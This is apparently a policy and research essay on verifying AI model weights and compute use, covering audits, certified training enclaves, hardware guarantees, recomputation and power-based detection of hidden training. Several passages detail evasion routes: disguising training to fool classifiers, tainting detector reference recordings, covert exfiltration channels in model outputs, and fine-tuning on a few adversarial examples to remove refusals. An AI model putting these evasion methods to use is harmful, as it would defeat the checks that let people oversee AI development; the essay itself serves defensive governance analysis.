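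SB 813 lets verifiers charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Companies therefore can't pay for a favorable result, but verifiers can still hope for repeat business. METR staffer Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. Auditors may also need other help from the companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of services that OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is twice the assumed price of an expert-led test.

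Auditors' access is another problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

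A voluntary audit can also help the company in court. Under SB 813, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive when someone sues over harm from a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm analysis, suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A lenient auditor whose report helps a company in lawsuits would be an example.

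According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's advisers now recommend going further, with state safety standards and compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that they want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Assignment would do more for independence than the rule on payment, because auditors would no longer need to please companies to get work. Even if the legislature adopts all these recommendations, California would have a way to accredit auditors but no list of approved weights.

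### The example caseload

At an audit rate of 2%, the authority audits 20 of the day's 1,000 submissions. If each audit uses a $20,000 agent test, the audits cost $400,000 a day, or $146 million a year. The makers spend another $100,000 a day on the automated battery. Expert-led audits would take as much money and as many staff as giving 20 models the same examination before approval, so self-certification wouldn't save anything.

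Suppose, as before, that 10 of the 1,000 daily submissions are dangerous. Under a bare declaration, all 10 could go on the list if their makers lied or made mistakes. Over a year, the authority would list 3,650 dangerous models, and its auditors would catch about 58 of them.

Automated scanning makes a much bigger difference than the audits. If the authority's own automated tests are as accurate as those assumed for pre-approval review, they flag about 59 models a day, and only one dangerous model a day goes straight onto the list. Giving all 59 flagged models eight hours of human review would take 83 staff on five-day weeks and cost about $94,000 a day. The makers of the other 941 models would still have an answer in three hours.

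| Form of self-certification | Wait for most makers | Total cost of checking per day | Dangerous models listed without further review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare declaration | 3 hours | $500,000 | 10 a day |
| Automated scanning, with review of flagged models | 3 hours | About $594,000 | 1 a day |
| Accredited body that runs agent tests on every model | At least 3 days | $20.4 million | Unknown |

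All three totals include the 20 audits. Choosing them purely at random would waste many of them. On an average day, auditors would examine 12 adapters or light fine-tunes and five quantised copies, which the authority could check with less work by reproducing them. Auditors would examine a newly trained model about once every 50 days.

A risk-based plan could give ten audits to the 20 heavy fine-tunes and new models, and ten to the 730 adapters, light fine-tunes and merges. A false declaration in the riskier group would then have a 40% chance of being detected, so a fine of 2.5 times the gain would be enough to deter it. For the other group, the fine would have to rise to about 91 times the gain.

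A dishonest maker would describe a heavy fine-tune as a light one. Measuring how far the weights moved wouldn't reliably expose the lie, because extensive training can produce a small change. The maker could easily edit its own training logs, so auditors may need records signed by the hardware that did the training.

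## Training inside certified enclaves

A certified training enclave trains the model, signs the training records, tests the result and signs the new weights, which can then go straight onto the allowlist. Because the machine that does the training signs the records, an applicant can't easily falsify them. Nobody appears to run an enclave for this purpose, but researchers have built prototypes of most of the parts.

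Reviewing training programs is attractive mainly because there are far fewer of them than models. If makers used 20 approved programs, each with a new version every month, the authority would review 240 versions a year, compared with 365,000 models in the example caseload.

### One fine-tune from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune an approved model of 8 billion parameters on its discharge letters. The enclave's operator starts a virtual machine inside a TEE and attaches a GPU with its own TEE. The CPU and GPU each send the hospital a signed report of what they have loaded. The hospital checks that the training software is the version the authority approved. It sends its letters only after this check, encrypted so that only the attested machine can read them.

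The enclave loads the parent model, hashes it and confirms that it is on the allowlist. It also hashes the tokenizer, the file that converts text into numbered tokens, because a different tokenizer would give the model different numbers for the same words.

Hashing the letters is harder than it sounds. Training software usually reads records from disk in random order, and the operator controls the disk, so someone could replace a record between the check and the training. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, solve this by hashing each record at the moment the software reads it, together with its position in the data set. Their prototype then multiplies the results:

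H = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n), modulo a large prime

where d₁ is the first record and h is the hash function. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the software can still read at random. But if anyone alters, removes or moves a record, H changes.

The authority limits training, for example to adapters of rank 16 or less and no more than 10 million tokens. The enclave can count the tokens as it processes them, so it can report the compute used, which is 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in this example.

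The required tests run before the weights leave the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs typical audit benchmarks on Meta's Llama-3.1 inside a TEE and publishes the signed results in a public registry. The design hides the weights from the tester and the test questions from the model's maker, who then can't train the model to pass them.

If the model passes, the enclave signs its hash and releases the weights. If it fails, the enclave deletes the weights and gives the hospital only the score, because an applicant could otherwise run the failed model on a chip that doesn't enforce the allowlist.

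The signed record would link the hashes of the parent model, training software, settings, data and new model, and include the compute used and the test scores. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' design, training and testing produce separate records. Anyone can link the two by checking that the trained model and the tested model have the same hash.

None of this proves that the data were harmless, because a hash alone doesn't show whether it was computed from discharge letters or weapons instructions. The signature proves that the model got the recorded score, but not that the tests were good enough. The authority has to settle both questions when it approves the procedure, before it knows who will use it or with what data.

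### What current chips can do

Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100, using about 52,000 instructions with answers. Llama-3.1-8B took about 268 minutes, and hashing and attestation added 0.2% when the data fitted in memory. Across all three models, these steps added at most 2.3%. The baseline also ran in a TEE, so these figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

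*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that slowdown on a server with eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip. For a model of 41 billion parameters, the TEE lengthened each training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. A model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of its weights for each token slowed by 11%. When the 41-billion-parameter model used one-byte numbers for faster training, the slowdown rose to 24%.

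All the slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs, while the arithmetic ran at full speed. A light fine-tune on a single GPU should therefore avoid most of it. Both authors work at the company Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reporting a small slowdown, but they compared the same machine with the protection on and off.

For now, enclaves suit adapters and light fine-tunes of small and medium models rather than larger jobs. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks the direct route that GPUs in separate servers normally use to exchange data. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers, and Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, leaving distributed training for future work.

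An enclave can also sign quantised copies. This is most useful when the conversion program gives slightly different results each time, because the authority then can't check a copy by reproducing it. Quantising Llama-3.1-8B took 813 seconds with the measurements and 774 without.

### The flexHEG proposal

Chipmakers designed today's TEEs mainly to keep customers' data private. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would add hardware built to enforce rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip and checks its work against the rules, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. If the rules concern only records of past work, the enclosure just has to make tampering visible. If they also restrict future work, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip when someone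 breaks in.

For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne would put the guarantee processor on the data path into and out of the AI chip, perhaps by replacing the network card. The processor could then count the FLOP in a training run without relying on the AI chip's report. In an enclave, a processor in that position could also check the parent model as it enters and sign the new weights as they leave.

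No one has measured the full design's overheads, so the only available figures are targets. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase becomes significant at 1–2% in ordinary use, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if it has high-level support.

The full version would also take 3.7 to 7.9 years to put in place, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimates. They expect it to take one to four years to build the hardware into leading chips, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. Even then, the older chips would still be good enough for fine-tuning, and a light fine-tune needs only one of them for a short time.

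Adding the hardware to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the chip. One version would read the GPU's memory directly, which NVIDIA's protected mode currently blocks. An authority would probably need NVIDIA's help to combine this version with the GPU's own TEE.

### Checking the work afterwards

An authority could also let makers train on ordinary machines and check the work later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme of this kind for large training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the maker would keep a transcript of the training, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector could then check whether retraining from the transcript would produce the weights in the snapshots. The scheme was meant to detect large forbidden runs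 within a few months. Shavit said that it doesn't cover small-scale training, so it would miss most of the example caseload.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to fine-tuning. The company divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over several training steps. It saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and commits to their hashes. After training, the checker picks some blocks and a TEE recomputes them, so the TEE never has to hold the whole model.

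Keeping this evidence made training 18–36% slower for Llama-3.1-8B and 11–28% slower for Qwen3-14B, depending on block size. The evidence for 2,048 Llama training examples took up at least 131 gigabytes. If storage grows in proportion, the 52,000 examples in Chantasantitam and colleagues' test would need about 3.3 terabytes.

Random checks work well against cheating that affects many blocks. If someone tampers with 100 blocks out of 1,000 and the checker recomputes 10, the chance of catching them is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

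But someone who wants a dangerous model on the allowlist needs to tamper only once. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so with four layers to a block, replacing all the weights at one step affects eight blocks. Randomly checking 1% of blocks would catch this about 8% of the time. Jin and colleagues suggest checking one block at every step, which would always expose a complete replacement. An attacker who replaced only four layers could still escape detection if the check at that step covered different layers.

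Checking every block would close this gap, but it is slow. With 16 examples per training step and the largest blocks in the Llama test, a run of 2,048 examples has 64 blocks. Recomputing them at 76 seconds each would take 81 minutes of TEE time, compared with 74 seconds for the training. Several TEEs could share the work.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a partial solution for older GPUs that have no TEE. The weights stay inside a TEE on the server's main processor. The TEE sends only the heavy calculations to the GPU and recomputes a random sample of them. The operator can't swap the weights between steps, because they never leave the TEE. The design was originally meant to prove that training limited what the model can reveal about any one person's data.

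### Proving the training mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the training followed the rules without revealing the data or relying on any special chip. This is much harder than proving that the weights changed by a limited amount. *VeriLoRA* (2025) provides such proofs for LoRA, the usual method of training an adapter. According to Jin and colleagues, it is restricted to adapters because the proofs require so much computation. They cite another system that takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single token of output from a model with 13 billion parameters.

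*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) claims far better results, also for adapters. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove each training step at 2,048 tokens, and less than 0.2 seconds to check the final proof. If each step handles 2,048 tokens, the $1 fine-tune on 10 million tokens has about 4,900 steps, so proving it would take 23 to 42 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the training itself. Proving 600 such jobs a day would require about 570 to 1,060 machines running continuously.

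Even those figures need independent confirmation, because they are hard to reconcile with a time of 15 minutes for one token. If the computation required fell enough, this would be the best evidence, since nobody could forge it by breaking into a chip.

| Source of evidence | Largest models tested | Overhead | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEEs on current GPUs | 8 billion parameters for signed fine-tuning, about 43 billion for training speed | Up to 2.3% for signing, plus 11–24% for the TEE on eight GPUs | Chips on sale; signing software is a prototype |
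| flexHEG | None | Unmeasured | 3.7–7.9 years for the built-in version |
| Recomputation in a TEE | 14 billion parameters | 11–36% on models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, plus storage and checking | Research prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Adapters only | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step, as claimed by Akgül and colleagues | Early research |

### How many GPUs the caseload needs

The 600 light fine-tunes take 20 minutes each, or 200 GPU-hours a day. Since 200 / 24 is 8.3, nine GPUs running continuously could do all of them. A 13% slowdown would raise that to ten.

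Testing the models takes more computing than training them. The automated tests take about 2.2 hours on one H100 for a model of 8 billion parameters, so testing 600 models a day takes about 1,330 GPU-hours, or 56 GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that the trusted execution environment reduced tokens processed per second by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. With a 21.1% reduction, the tests would take 27% longer and need 71 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid got the slowdown on a single newer GPU below 1% by changing the software, so much of it may be avoidable.

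Training and testing together would need about 81 GPUs, which cost roughly $5,800 a day at $3 per GPU-hour. The 19 heavy fine-tunes would need at least 230 GPUs if each takes 290 GPU-hours. A large cloud company could easily supply both. If the light jobs all arrived during an eight-hour working day and had to finish within it, the enclave would need three times as many GPUs for them.

Long agent tests would need far more compute. If every test uses 68 GPUs for three days and 600 models arrive each day, testing would occupy about 122,000 GPUs at once. An enclave makes approved training easy to verify, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for thorough testing. The authority therefore has to decide which parent models are safe enough for their derivatives to need only the automated battery.

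The wait for approval also depends mostly on testing. Running the battery on one GPU takes about 2.8 hours at the slower TEE speed, instead of 2.2, while hashing the model and producing the signed report take about half a minute. Tests take much longer when the model has to write out its answers. For Chantasantitam and colleagues, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge took 8 to 14 minutes, while translating about 3,000 sentences took two to four hours. Multiple-choice safety tests would be similarly fast, but they wouldn't show what a model writes when someone asks it for help with a crime.

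### How a signed model could still be dangerous

The safest rule is for the enclave to reject any input it doesn't hash. If the approved program read its learning rate, or the location of some extra training data, from an unhashed file, the operator could change the training completely while every entry in the signed record remained correct. The enclave should also record every training attempt. Otherwise, an applicant could repeat the training with different random seeds until a dangerous model happened to pass.

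Harmful training data can make a model unsafe even if the code and settings are exactly as approved. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples compromised a model's safety training. The experiment cost less than $0.20 using OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and required no changes to the training code.

Tests inside the enclave should catch a model that has stopped refusing altogether. They are less likely to catch one that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a rare phrase. The enclave could scan the data before training, but ten bad examples would be easy to miss among thousands of ordinary ones. The data's hash is more useful after something goes wrong, when investigators can demand the original records and check them against it, provided that applicants are required to keep those records.

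Physical attacks are a more basic problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude them from their security claims, along with side channels, which are clues such as timing or memory use that can reveal a secret without breaking the encryption. Those exclusions may be reasonable when a cloud company with a reputation to protect rents machines to customers, but they are much less so when a company trains its own models in its own enclave, because it has both physical access to the machine and a motive to cheat.

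Even a few compromised chips would matter, because a single false signature could put a dangerous model on the list. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest thoroughly examining one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would catch at least one compromised device 63% of the time if 1,000 were compromised, but only 1% of the time if ten were.

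An authority could reduce this risk by certifying only independent facilities and inspecting them. It should also keep the key that signs allowlist entries itself, and treat each chip's report as evidence when deciding whether to sign. It could then stop accepting reports from a chip it no longer trusts and withdraw the models it approved based on that chip's reports.

All of these reports also depend on the chip vendors' keys. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype, someone checking a record has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA. A thief who stole a vendor's signing keys, or a government that forced the vendor to use them, could make a fake enclave look genuine. Having two vendors doesn't help much, because their chips protect different parts of the job and an attacker may need to defeat only one. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that the hardware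 is hard to audit.

Aarne and Petrie propose a stronger arrangement, in which two rival groups of countries each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so a backdoor in one wouldn't be enough to defeat the safeguard. They suggest this might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the system's cost. The extra expense would probably be worthwhile for an international allowlist but hard to justify for a hospital's adapter.

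### Encrypting the finished weights

If someone alters the weights after they leave the enclave, controlled chips will not run them, but old or unregistered chips still will.

The enclave could encrypt the weights before they leave. A server run by the authority would give the decryption key only to chips that prove they enforce the allowlist, and the weights would be readable only inside those chips' TEEs. This also makes approval easier to withdraw, because the server can stop giving out the key. The delay should be small. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted link to a GPU carries about 10 gigabytes a second, so a 140-gigabyte model would take about 14 seconds to load.

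Encrypting a derivative of an open-weight model does little, because anyone with the same parent and similar data can repeat the fine-tune elsewhere and keep the result unencrypted. Encryption is much more useful for closed models, but Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising one device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Copies could then spread without limit.

It would also stop people from studying or modifying the finished model on their own machines, which is the main reason to want open weights. The chips also aren't ready. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list "model locking" among the hardware controls in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, but acknowledge that not all of these could be deployed today.

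### Privacy for the hospital, power for the operator

The hospital has good reason to prefer an enclave to pre-approval review or an audit, since nobody outside the hospital has to see its patients' letters. The enclave can scan the data, train the model and run the tests while the operator sees only encrypted files. Gloria Z similarly argues that preventing misuse doesn't require reading people's data.

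This protection depends on what the approved software does. A TEE can prove that a program is running unaltered, but this doesn't prevent the program from sending the letters to another server if it was written to do so. The hospital therefore needs to be able to inspect the source code, or trust someone who has. Test results can also leak information, because a fine-tuned model may repeat parts of a letter in its answers. Releasing only the scores would prevent most of this, but a hospital appealing a failed test would then have no record of what its model did wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to show the answers only to the hospital.

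The operator can't read the letters, but it can still refuse the job, delay it or charge too much. It could also decline to support a new training method, which would hurt researchers more than hospitals. If only a few facilities were certified, they would have a lot of power over who could adapt AI models.

Countries without their own facilities would be in the weakest position. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. He argues that open-weight models give other countries one of their best chances of adapting AI to their own needs, and that restricting access without a supervised alternative would push the work into places with less oversight. He would rather have chips keep attested logs of training and limit the compute available for unattested work. The limit wouldn't stop someone from fine-tuning a model on ten harmful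 examples, because such changes take almost no compute, as Gomes himself points out.

Certifying several competing operators in different countries would help more, as long as they all ran the same published software. But the authority would have to inspect every site, and each new site would give attackers another set of machines to target.

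## Allowing inference but not training

An inference-only restriction bars everyone from using controlled chips to train or modify a model. This reduces approval work because it rules out most of the models that would otherwise need approval. No country appears to enforce such a rule. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes an international agreement that comes close, proposed by Scher and colleagues in 2025. It would monitor and restrict or prohibit training above certain amounts of compute, while allowing inference.

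### Three versions of the rule

The strictest version bans all training on controlled chips. The list then stops growing, except for models trained on chips outside the system. That might suit governments that want to pause AI development, but nobody could fix a fault in a listed model by retraining it.

A second version allows training at a few named sites, which inspectors watch closely, and limits all other controlled chips to inference. Someone still has to approve new models as they arrive.

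The third version also lets chips combine listed models with listed adapters. A hospital could then use an adapter that a named site had trained for it, as long as the chip checked the parent model, the adapter and the combination. This restores much of the lost customisation, but each adapter needs approval again.

Hardware could make the restriction permanent. Gloria Z considers chips with a model's weights fused into the metal, which could run nothing else. These are possible in theory, but they would need special manufacturing, and every new model would need new chips. Inference-only chips would be more flexible, and Scher and Thiergart include them among the technologies whose development needs to start early.

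### What happens to the example caseload

Under the strictest version, all 1,000 daily submissions are refused, so the evaluators have no work. If the named sites train only new models, one submission a day reaches the evaluators. Expert-led testing of that model takes about 140 staff working five-day weeks and costs $200,000 a day, or $73 million a year, compared with $73 billion a year for all 1,000 daily submissions. If the named sites also accept the 19 heavy fine-tunes, the cost rises to $4 million a day. Running the automated battery on 600 adapters would add only $60,000 a day.

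The other submissions have no route to approval, although many of them are harmless. The 140-gigabyte example model needs at least two 80-gigabyte H100s, while its four-bit copy fits on one. Refusing the 250 quantised copies would therefore force some users to rent twice as many chips for no safety benefit.

This is easy to fix without allowing training. The authority could make and list the common quantised copies itself when it approves the parent model, or approved software could round the weights after checking them.

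The 600 adapters and light fine-tunes are a bigger loss. They would include models tuned for hospital letters or for a language the parent model handles badly, and also some with their refusals removed. The rule is meant to avoid the work of telling these apart, so it excludes them all.

### Making chips refuse to train

The most direct method is to let controlled chips run only approved inference software. This software loads weights on the allowlist and produces answers, but it contains no code for calculating or saving changes to the weights. The chip's signed report shows that this software is running.

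But AI chips are general-purpose, and the same multiplications can serve a chatbot, a training run or a weather forecast. Under this method, a weather service would also need approval for its forecasting program. If the authority instead lets owners run their own code, it needs other evidence of what the code did.

Even a perfect report covers only one TEE, so the operator could still train another model in a separate virtual machine or on chips that nobody registered. Gloria Z therefore wants auditors to check that the operator's declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the declarations leave nothing out. The last check is the hardest, and she says it has no settled design.

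Recomputation can test whether an operator's declarations are accurate. For each job, the operator declares the model, input, output and time, using hashes to keep the contents private. An auditor then picks jobs at random and has them rerun in a secure facility. As with audits of self-certified models, the chance of catching a false declaration rises with the number of checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of records. However, the auditor can't pick jobs that the operator never declared.

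Cankaya and colleagues address part of this gap with network taps. A device on every cable out of the data centre hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor, while the operator keeps the traffic. The auditor can later choose a hash and ask the operator to produce the matching traffic and identify the declared job that explains it. The device also overwrites spare fields in each packet and evens out the packet timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

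Some information could still escape inside the model's answers. Rerunning a job doesn't always give exactly the same result, so an auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an operator can use them to carry about 0.1 bits per token. That sounds negligible, but for 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, it comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, someone could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, and a 100-megabyte adapter in 20 seconds. Cankaya and colleagues think more exactly repeatable inference could close most of this channel. Nobody has yet tested the full design on hardware. The design also doesn't directly prevent hidden work, though it makes the results hard to get out.

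A memory check tests whether a GPU is holding the declared weights. The auditor requests a quick calculation on those weights, and the answer arrives late if they aren't in the GPU's fast memory. This can expose a swapped model, but an 8-billion-parameter model fills only 16 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, so the auditor would also have to account for the other 64.

Scher and Thiergart find limits on the links between chips especially promising. They suggest groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow connection to the outside. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and four bytes per token, a group needs to send only about 1 megabyte a second to deliver its answers. Training one model across several groups requires them to exchange an adjustment for every weight at each step. For a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per adjustment, that is 140 gigabytes, which would take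 nearly four hours to send over a link of 10 megabytes a second.

This could block a very large training run, though better distributed training methods might weaken the limit. It would not prevent fine-tuning within a group. At the training speed assumed earlier, 128 chips could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in 2.3 hours, and a light fine-tune needs only one chip.

### What a hidden one per cent can do

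Gloria Z gives an example of how small the missing share can be. She wrote the post in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it doesn't necessarily represent the institute's position. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and its operator hides 1% of the work:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

The post compares this with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a treaty proposed by MIRI. With the chips running at full speed, the hidden share would reach that limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which the post rounds to 100. It would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, these times become about 289 and 29 days.

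For fine-tunes, 1% is far too much to overlook, because it equals 100 GPUs, which could complete 7,200 of the $1 fine-tunes every day. To rule out a single one, an auditor would have to account for all but 20 chip-minutes of the data centre's 240,000 daily chip-hours, or all but one part in 720,000.

Power meters come nowhere near that precision. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

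power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter measures only total energy, and the operator can change the energy per operation through the number format, the data or the chip's voltage. Suppose the operator declares 100 operations, and an honest run could use anything from 1.0 to 1.2 units of energy for each. An operator who uses 1.0 can put another 20 units into hidden operations before the total looks suspicious, which is enough for 40 of them if each uses 0.5 units.

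Measurements on NVIDIA A100s gave a worst-case bound on hidden work of 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The researchers also found a schedule that could hide at least 41%. When the auditor could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and impose other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%. At 5.9%, hidden work in Gloria Z's data centre could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

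Meters inside the chip could measure its computation more directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests recording clock cycles or similar measures, ideally in a secure enclave. The auditor would then have to trust the chip.

### Telling training from inference

An auditor may not need to count every operation if training looks different from inference. For the same number of tokens, training takes about three times as much arithmetic. It also updates the weights, which causes a brief, distinctive dip in power use.

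Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier on 1,404 runs across nine GPU models, and it identified training with 98.2% accuracy. They then tested 20 ways of disguising training. When the attacker could study an earlier version of the classifier, the improved version caught 43–87% of training that used an unfamiliar disguise. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. The method depends on tamper-resistant readings, because an operator who controls the software could otherwise fake them.

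An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small adapter updates with ordinary inference. A classifier that hadn't been trained on this disguise detected it 48–88% of the time, and adding a rule based on the power dip raised this to at least 98%.

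That disguise is a serious problem for an allowlist, because most of the example caseload is adapters and light fine-tunes. The four disguises in the study slowed training by 28–69%. That could ruin a large training run, but at worst it would raise the cost of a $1 job to a little over $3.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a detector to recognize permitted work and flag anything else. This suits an allowlist because the detector needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

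The detector's weak point is the recordings of permitted work used to set its alarm threshold. In one test, adding 18 five-second recordings of training to the original 340 made the detector miss the best-hidden training completely. It raised no alarm on permitted work, so an auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to be present when the recordings are made and regularly run known training to test the alarm. A company that serves many models would also need recordings of all its different workloads.

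A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rise and fall in power use as thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but over a day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training tests, the disguise required 93–267% more compute to get the same result. The method isn't meant for small jobs, and the simulated data centre counted as innocent even when it was running four small training jobs and four fine-tunes in the background.

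| Test | Equipment | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings from nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one H200, one small model | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged, but as low as zero if training gets into the reference recordings |
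| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data-centre meter | At least 96% caught | At least 87% caught over a day |

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the recordings in which no training took place. At that rate, if all 10,000 GPUs in a data centre were running permitted work, it would flag about 306 of them at any moment. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but give short fine-tunes more chance to finish unnoticed.

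Human sources probably need to supplement the technical checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work alongside chip security, network taps and physical sensors. It predicts that operators could get around the technical measures until much more research is done, while the human ones could start with little preparation. A whistleblower might well notice a secret training run that lasts months, but one engineer could much more easily hide a 20-minute fine-tune.

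### Adapting a model without changing its weights

Under the rule, people can still change what a listed model does without changing its weights or their hash. They can put instructions and examples in a long prompt, or have a program search for better prompts. They can use retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, check its work and try again.

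Automated prompt search can compete with training. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a model read records of its own attempts and rewrite its prompt. On the tasks they tried, this beat a common form of reinforcement learning by up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

Long prompts can replace some local-language fine-tunes. In 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2025) found that nearly all of the benefit in such tests came from the translated sentences, and that fine-tuning a small translation model on them worked about as well as prompting.

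Allowing inference but not training works when the useful material fits in a prompt. A hospital with millions of letters would have to retrieve a few relevant ones for each prompt, and the model might never pick up the hospital's style as reliably as a fine-tuned model would.

Long prompts also cost more to run. If a manual has 250,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs at least

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 250,000 = 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

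to read it. After 120 readings, the user has spent as much compute as the $1 fine-tune took. Software can save the processed manual and reuse it, but that takes up memory.

| Refused submission | Number a day | Closest substitute under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters and light fine-tunes | 600 | Long prompts, retrieval or prompt search |
| Quantised copies | 250 | Copies made and listed by the authority |
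| Merges | 130 | Running both parents and choosing between their answers |
| Heavy fine-tunes | 19 | Training at a named site, where the rule allows it |
| Newly trained models | 1 | Training at a named site, where the rule allows it |

The substitutes for training also help attackers. Someone can give a listed model dangerous documents or connect it to hacking tools without changing its weights. But the rule blocks the easiest way to remove a model's refusals, so an attacker has to find a prompt that gets past them each time. This is usually harder and gives the developer a chance to respond.

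*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may stop being reliable as models gain more from extra computing at inference time. If a listed model with a good scaffold can do what previously required a new model, the authority has to test models with good scaffolds before approving them.

### Training data from permitted inference

Inference can make up much of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it, but under the earlier assumption, chips do that arithmetic at a tenth of the speed they reach in training. Writing therefore takes 20 units of chip time for every six of training, or 77% of the total. If the developer trains on only a quarter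 of the answers, writing's share rises to 93%.

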